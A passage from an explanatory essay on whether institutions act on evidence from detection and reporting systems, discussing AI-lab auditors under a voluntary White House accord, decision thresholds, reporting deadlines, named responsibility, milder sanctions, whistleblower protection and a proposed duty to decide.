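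Reporting only passes the evidence to another institution, which may not act on it either. The AI Office may investigate the reports it receives, and California's emergency office may tell the governor and legislature about those it receives, but neither has to penalise anyone.

### Who pays the auditors?

Outside auditors could check whether a company acts on what it finds. Under a voluntary AI safety accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised on 3 December 2026 to set up an internal safety team and appoint an outside auditor by the end of the month. Both are meant to monitor the safety of the company's models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that by 31 January 2027 the companies must also have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent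 committee of each board review compliance.

Under the accord, auditors start work on a schedule, so no incident has to occur first. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which auditors must finish. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise and risks embarrassment, but the accord sets no fine.

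An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

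AI companies will hire their own auditors under the accord, much as the Gujarat factories did. The auditors' bias could be smaller than in Gujarat, because large AI companies, and perhaps the firms that audit them, have more of a reputation to protect. Paying auditors from a common fund would still be a cheap precaution.

The companies' pledge also concerns the safety of models, which need not include how the companies handle evidence about users. An auditor could check this handling by reading a random sample of flagged accounts that staff had decided not to refer to the police, though this would mean another stranger reading private chats. If 5 per cent of those decisions were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about ten mistakes. If only one in 200 was wrong, the sample would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none, so an audit is better for finding a bad policy than a rare, terrible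 mistake.

### Thresholds, deadlines and a named person

Agreeing in advance on a threshold for action makes a warning harder to explain away. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), by Ken Hillman and colleagues, reports a test of this approach in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve of them gave staff a list of danger signs, such as an abnormal pulse, and told them to call an emergency team if a patient showed any of these signs. Staff there called a team for 8.7 of every 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But they called one for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. Deaths and other emergencies were about equally common in both groups of hospitals.

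A clear threshold can nearly triple calls and still leave most warnings unanswered, even where lives are at stake and nobody is accusing anyone. A fixed threshold can also be wrong, as was OpenAI's old requirement that a threat be imminent.

Deadlines make it harder for an institution to delay a case, but they encourage it to report before it knows much. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious data breach. In 2018, a few months after the rule took effect, Britain's data regulator said its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week, and that about a third of them concerned breaches that did not need reporting. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems reduce this pressure a little by allowing an incomplete first report. A deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives the company a reason to delay confirming that the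 incident happened.

Heavy penalties for silence can make over-reporting worse. Banks must report suspicious payments to the authorities, and in the United States they and other financial firms filed more than four million such reports in 2023. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if the fines for missing a criminal are too high, banks report so many harmless customers that investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

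When several people share a decision, each can assume that another will take it. The EU's Code of Practice asks AI companies to say who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each serious risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying and offers companies a checklist. The Code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money and information, which they need to carry out their responsibilities.

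British banks have worked under a similar rule since 2016. In a 2020 evaluation by their regulator, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the rule had improved individual behaviour, though banks have an incentive to tell their regulator this. A named person who will be blamed for a missed attack, but not for a needless police visit, may act defensively and refer almost everyone to the police.

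### Milder responses that need less proof

An institution that can only expel a student or do nothing will often do nothing. Under the cost threshold, *W* / (*W* + *M*), a mild response needs less proof because it does an innocent person much less harm, which makes *W* smaller. With *M*, the cost of a missed offence, at 1:

| Response | Cost if the person is innocent (*W*) | Probability of guilt needed |
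|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | 9 | 90% |
| Supervised resit | 0.5 | 33% |
| Asking the student to explain the essay | 0.1 | 9% |

These figures are invented, and they favour the milder responses because they are based on the assumption that every response would repair the same amount of harm. Still, a lecturer who would need to be 90 per cent sure before seeking an expulsion could reasonably ask to talk to the student on a slight suspicion.

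The best-known test of small, certain penalties comes from Hawaii. Courts there had often let people on probation fail several drug tests before imposing a long prison sentence. Under a programme called HOPE, every failed test led promptly to a few days in jail. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported a trial with 493 people in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009). After a year, the police had arrested 21 per cent of those on the programme for new crimes, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. But when researchers repeated the trial in four other states, with about 1,500 people, they found no significant overall difference in new arrests. Making penalties more certain may work only under some conditions, such as having a judge who believes in the programme.

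Mild responses have their own risks. Lecturers may use them on far more people with far less evidence, for example by quietly marking down essays that look AI-written. Mild responses can also replace serious action. When Meta charged suspected scammers higher prices, many stayed on the platform.

### Reviewing decisions to do nothing

Most institutions let an accused person appeal but give nobody a way to challenge a decision to drop the case. Since 2013, victims of crime in England and Wales have been able to ask prosecutors to review a decision not to charge a suspect. A university could likewise let a lecturer ask someone outside the department to review a dismissed case. This would take staff time and prolong the wait for the student, who may be innocent, so it would need a short time limit and a rule against repeated requests.

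Staff who know about ignored evidence often suffer for speaking up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in the United States in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Senior managers have also tried to unmask critics. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

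Protecting people who report problems can bring out a great deal of information. In 2001 Denmark promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In exchange, Denmark gave up the chance to punish most of those mistakes, which makes sense for honest errors but not for deliberate misuse. Some people may report a colleague or student out of spite, so an institution still has to check the reports it receives.

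SB 53 protects employees who deal with the most serious safety risks. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The updates make it harder for a company to acknowledge a report and then forget it. But the protection concerns catastrophic danger, so a reviewer worried about a single armed user might not qualify.

Published counts would let outsiders calculate how often an institution acts on the evidence it receives. To be useful, they should include flags received, cases opened, and cases closed without action, with the reasons for closing them. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it, but the numbers will probably be small because the threshold for a critical incident is high.

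People also change their behaviour when they know others will judge them by a number. After New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, surgeons and hospitals began choosing healthier patients, and sicker ones fared worse, according to *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues. A university could raise its action rate without investigating any more cases by discouraging lecturers from recording weak suspicions. An auditor could detect this by comparing the records with what lecturers said they had seen.

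### Should institutions have to act?

Detection without a duty to act gives false assurance. If a university says it uses detection software, employers may trust its degrees more than they should, and honest students may believe that someone is dealing with cheating. Offenders soon learn that being flagged has no consequences, so the rule mainly misleads the people it is supposed to protect. Legislators can make the same mistake if they treat a marking or reporting law as a solution and put off stronger measures.

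But there is also a case for keeping discretion as a safeguard, because people on the spot know things that no rule can anticipate. A second experiment in Gujarat supports this. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes how the state more than doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more often. The researchers estimated that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose which plants to visit. Removing discretion over punishment may not help either. In 2008 a task force of the American Psychological Association found no good evidence that "zero tolerance" rules, which impose set penalties regardless of circumstances, had made American schools safer.

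Rules that rely on detection depend heavily on how people use their discretion. Inspectors in Gujarat used it to find the worst polluters, while Meta's internal documents suggest that its managers used theirs partly to protect revenue. Discretion is easier to defend when the person using it doesn't profit from inaction and must explain their decisions to someone else.

A duty to decide would be a compromise. The institution would have to review each serious flag by a set date and record what it did and why, but it could still choose to do nothing. At five minutes a case, recording reasons for the 12,080 flags in the invented chatbot example would take about 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. The main weakness is that busy staff may paste the same stock reason into every file, and nobody will know unless an outsider reads some of them.
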